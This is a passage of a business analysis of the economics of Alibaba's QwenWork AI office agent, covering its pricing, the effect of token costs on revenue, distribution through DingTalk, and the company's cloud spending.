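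If a million people paid the 78-yuan beta price, QwenWork would bring in 234 million yuan a quarter, about 5% of the division's September revenue. QwenWork could therefore succeed as a product and still barely affect Alibaba's results.

The division's loss is also a poor guide to whether QwenWork makes money. The division spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue in September, down from 5.2 in June, but that spending includes the labs that train the models. 饶 reports that Alibaba attributed the increase in the loss from a year earlier to AI investment and the cost of running the Qwen app.

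### The routes to revenue

Alibaba earns no outside revenue when QwenWork calls a Qwen model for a free user. One Alibaba unit may charge another for the computing, but the group's accounts remove such internal payments, which totaled 18.3 billion yuan across all its businesses in the June quarter. 象先志 makes this point about QwenWork and lists three steps between token use and revenue: the user has to accept the result, pay for it and then renew.

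A customer can pay in several ways, and free weights and a cheap default affect each one differently.

| Route | What the customer buys | Effect of free weights | Effect of a cheap default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | A personal plan or a seat for each employee | Some companies build their own assistant | Each subscriber costs less to serve |
| Credits | Use beyond the plan's allowance | Little direct effect | Fewer extra packs and upgrades |
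| API calls | Tokens for the customer's own software | Some customers run the model themselves | More customers try the cheap model first |
| Cloud computing | Processors, storage and hosting | Some companies rent servers to run the weights | Each task needs less computing |
| DingTalk | QwenWork seats for existing customers | Little direct effect | Trials cost less to offer |

Enterprise subscriptions are the most predictable of these. In August, a seat in the standard enterprise edition cost 198 yuan a month and included credits. The team version of the Token Plan cost the same per seat, which 象先志 takes as a sign that Alibaba's pricing is converging. But the company still charged for one agent by the token, another by the search and a third by the size of the service.

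Credits also protect Alibaba from uncertainty about token prices. Many in the industry expect token prices to keep falling, but Wu expects model and cloud prices to rise for the next one or two years because new servers cost more than twice as much to deploy as they did last year. If Wu is right, a model that needs fewer tokens becomes more valuable to anyone selling a fixed monthly plan.

Alibaba releases free weights to attract cloud customers. Alibaba (2026) counts more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 models that developers have built from them, and expects some of this use to become cloud revenue. A company that downloads Flash-Next needs a server with enough memory for 180 billion parameters, which it can rent from Alibaba Cloud or a competitor. A company with its own servers may never pay Alibaba anything.

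The licence gives API and subscription sales some protection from competitors, but a company can still run the model for its own staff without buying tokens or seats. Banks and other large firms with strict data rules are the most likely to do this, and they could otherwise have bought thousands of seats.

At the November results call, Wu doubted that an app without a distinctive, stronger model could keep its users for long, and called apps that share the same model highly replaceable. This view suggests a reason for keeping some models closed, and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private fits it.

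QwenWork's longer November model menu fits Alibaba's strategy less well, because competitors can also offer DeepSeek and MiniMax models. But Wu's argument is stronger for chatbots than for office agents, because a company that leaves QwenWork also has to move its skills, permissions, scheduled tasks and software connections, even if the new agent runs the same model.

The greater risk to Alibaba's more expensive models is its own cheap one, Qwen3.8-Flash. At the API prices given earlier, a customer who switches from Qwen3.8-Max to Flash has to use about 13 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. With Flash as QwenWork's default, people learn that it is good enough for most work, and some of them will then choose it on the API too. But many of these customers would never have paid for Max, so Alibaba does not lose a Max sale every time someone chooses Flash.

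### A 75% cut in tokens, with assumed figures

Alibaba says that Standard mode uses 75% fewer tokens per task. In this example, which uses invented amounts, a customer runs 50 tasks a month at 1 million tokens each, and Alibaba spends 1 yuan to serve each million tokens. The customer pays either a flat 100 yuan a month or 2 yuan per million tokens. "Left over" means revenue minus the cost of serving, in yuan.

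| Monthly use | Tokens | Cost of serving | Left over, flat plan | Metered revenue | Left over, metered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, before the cut | 50 million | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 tasks, after the cut | 12.5 million | 12.5 | 87.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 200 tasks, after the cut | 50 million | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The cut saves Alibaba 37.5 yuan per customer on the flat plan but reduces its revenue by 75 yuan per customer on the metered plan. Metered revenue returns to 100 yuan only if the customer runs four times as many tasks, and the same growth on the flat plan uses up the whole saving.

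If tokens per task fall by a fraction *r*, the number of tasks has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*) to keep token revenue constant. A 50% cut requires twice as many tasks, and a 90% cut requires ten times as many. If the price per token also halves, a 75% cut requires eight times as many.

Fourfold growth is possible with agents, because a scheduled task can run all day without anyone prompting it. It is less likely for reports and slides. A manager who needs one market report a week won't order four just because they are cheaper, and somebody still has to read and check each one.

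QwenWork combines the two plans by charging a monthly fee that covers a limited number of credits. For example, a 100-yuan plan might include 50 million tokens and charge 2 yuan for each extra million.

| Tasks per month | Left over before the cut | Left over after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 yuan | 95 yuan |
| 50 | 50 yuan | 87.5 yuan |
| 80 | 80 yuan | 80 yuan |
| 120 | 120 yuan | 70 yuan |

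Alibaba now earns more from customers who run fewer than 80 tasks and less from those who run more. The customer with 120 tasks used to buy 70 million extra tokens and now stays within the allowance. MuleRun had many heavy users like this. But one new subscriber with 50 tasks would bring in 87.5 yuan after serving costs, more than the 50 yuan lost on the heavy user.

A shortage of chips makes the cut even more attractive. Wu expects demand for computing to exceed supply for several years. The customer with 120 tasks now needs 90 million fewer tokens a month. If Alibaba can sell that capacity to someone else at the metered price, it earns another 90 yuan after costs, for a total of 160 yuan from the same chips, compared with 120 before the cut.

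This may be the best financial argument for a cheap default, but it depends on the server shortage. If Alibaba had idle servers, it would have no other buyer for the saved tokens, and losing sales of extra credits would matter more.

### DingTalk as a sales channel

第一新声 cites an estimate that Alibaba spent about 6 billion yuan promoting the Qwen app around the 2026 Spring Festival, or about 144 yuan for each daily user it gained. Even if all of those users had bought the cheapest office plan, at 19 yuan a month, Alibaba would have needed more than seven months of fees to recover the campaign's cost.

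DingTalk gives QwenWork a cheaper way to reach companies. It already holds the documents and staff lists of more than 20 million organisations. Alibaba calls QwenWork's links with DingTalk and Alibaba Cloud "a natural gateway" to its business customers. Employees can try the agent in an app they already use, and employers can buy seats from an existing supplier.

These organisations don't spend much on DingTalk, however. Its 2025 revenue of a little over 4 billion yuan averaged roughly 200 yuan per organisation. A single QwenWork seat at August's enterprise price costs 2,376 yuan a year, about 12 times as much. Many organisations presumably pay nothing, which lowers the average, but most of DingTalk's customers would still face a much larger bill with QwenWork.

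If 1% of them bought five seats each, Alibaba would sell a million seats and earn about 2.4 billion yuan a year. That would be a very good result for a new office product, but only 8% of Wu's 30 billion yuan target for models and applications. Most of the rest would have to come from API sales and other software.

The cheap default helps because most people who try an agent won't buy it. At the invented costs above, giving a million employees 50 free tasks each would cost Alibaba 12.5 million yuan after the cut, down from 50 million.

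### A recorder and an edition for online shops

Alibaba launched the QwenNote A2, a recording card for QwenWork, on 22 September. DoNews reports that owners can also use it to give the agent a task with one spoken sentence. The card costs 1,199 yuan, about the same as six months of an enterprise seat.

Alibaba is paid for each recorder only once, so the device is more useful to it as a source of work for the agent. After a sales meeting, a user may want minutes, a follow-up email and a revised quotation, all of which use credits. A company with a year of meetings stored in QwenWork also has a good reason to renew its subscription. But the recorder doesn't help Alibaba reach people who are unwilling to record their meetings, or whose clients would object.

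The e-commerce edition is aimed at customers Alibaba knows especially well. Nearly 100 people were working on it in the autumn. Alibaba wanted it ready before the shopping festival on 11 November and launched it in October. DoNews describes a tool for analysing sales across several platforms and producing marketing material, and says it was not meant to run a shop by itself. It started with Alibaba's own marketplaces, Taobao and Tmall, with outside platforms to follow.

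Wu told analysts in November that the share of e-commerce users who pay was still rising, but gave neither the share nor the number of users. Alibaba had reason to be careful with merchants. 饶 reports that the platform's earlier AI tools disappointed several of them because the tools distorted product pictures, produced text that needed too much work and charged extra for some functions. A distorted picture is worse for a shop than a clumsy sentence in an internal report, since it can lead to returns and complaints.

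Alibaba could earn from this edition through subscriptions and through the advertising that merchants buy when their shops do well. A tool that raised merchants' sales would therefore be worth more to Alibaba than its price. However, Alibaba's revenue from advertising and other marketing services for merchants fell 5% in the September quarter, although it grew 1% on a like-for-like basis. Merchants who are already spending less on advertising may not want another monthly bill.

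Alibaba has evidence that trading companies will pay for AI. Accio, its AI workbench for global trade, had 100,000 paying companies in the September quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026). But Accio's success with businesses that trade across borders doesn't guarantee that a small Taobao shop will subscribe to QwenWork.

### More cloud demand or lower profits

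Wu's case for agents rests mainly on cloud demand. An agent run uses tens of times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and sometimes more than a hundred times, according to 第一新声. The agent's tools also run largely on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Alibaba spent more in both quarters partly because it expected agents to need CPU capacity, as 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports for the September quarter.

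Alibaba can sell this computing even to companies that never use QwenWork. Wu argued in March that stronger models make Alibaba's other cloud services more attractive to customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Results since then are consistent with his argument. AI-related revenue grew 45% in a single quarter between June and September, while the cloud division's margin rose from about 12% to 14.5%.

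Some banks share Wu's optimism. Bank of America Securities called Alibaba "one of the most compelling AI plays in China", and Morgan Stanley made it a Top Pick because it expected higher capital spending to improve returns in the medium term. Alibaba quoted both opinions in its August summary of its results, and it had an incentive to choose favourable ones.

These figures are good evidence that AI raises demand for Alibaba's cloud, but weaker evidence about QwenWork. By June, before QwenWork existed, AI-related revenue had more than doubled year on year for 12 consecutive quarters. Much of the growth comes from other companies that train and run their own models.

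Heavier use of AI applications does not automatically bring profit, because every task has a computing cost. Alibaba also has to show that it can keep its new servers busy and earn cash from them. Over the two quarters, its free cash flow was negative 79 billion yuan and its capital spending was 118 billion yuan.

Most of that spending has yet to reduce adjusted profit. If all of it went on equipment that lasts five years, it would add about 5.9 billion yuan of depreciation per quarter, two thirds of the cloud division's September-quarter profit. The new servers will also bring in revenue, and Wu expects AI computing to recover its cost within three years, but the depreciation would continue even if growth slowed.

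Price competition makes that recovery harder. According to 第一新声, China's AI companies spent two years in a prisoner's dilemma, each giving services away because the others did. Alibaba and ByteDance now both charge for office features, which should help. But Alibaba is still in a weaker position, because ByteDance's Doubao assistant has more than 345 million monthly users and Alibaba set its prices low to catch up.

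Investors already had reasons for concern before QwenWork. After Alibaba reported results in November 2025, Morningstar cut its forecasts of the company's adjusted profit by 5% to 7%, citing losses in quick commerce and higher AI investment, though it still considered the shares undervalued. MNI's *Alibaba Group Holding* called the same results negative for creditors, partly because of capital spending. A year later, quick-commerce losses have shrunk, but the spending continues.

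Alibaba's results for the September 2026 quarter show the same split between sales and profit when compared with analysts' forecasts. AI Labs and Applications had revenue of 4.44 billion yuan, about a quarter above the forecast of 3.52 billion, according to Securities Times. The group's adjusted net profit was 19.9 billion yuan, a quarter below the forecast of 26.6 billion. Proactive's *Alibaba beats revenue estimates but misses earnings forecasts as AI investment weighs* (2026) links the shortfall to AI investment.

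Alibaba's management has become more careful about spending. Its finance chief, Toby Xu, promised prudent investment, better returns on capital and positive free cash flow as early as possible, 信報 reports. Wu expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 as T-Head supplies more chips. Wu also said Alibaba might scale back its long-term plans for building data centres because of new export controls on computing power.

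With fewer data centres, Alibaba would have less computing capacity for everything it sells, including QwenWork. Using Qwen3.8-Flash for routine reports would then free capacity for customers who pay more, which would give Alibaba an even stronger reason to keep a cheap model as the default.
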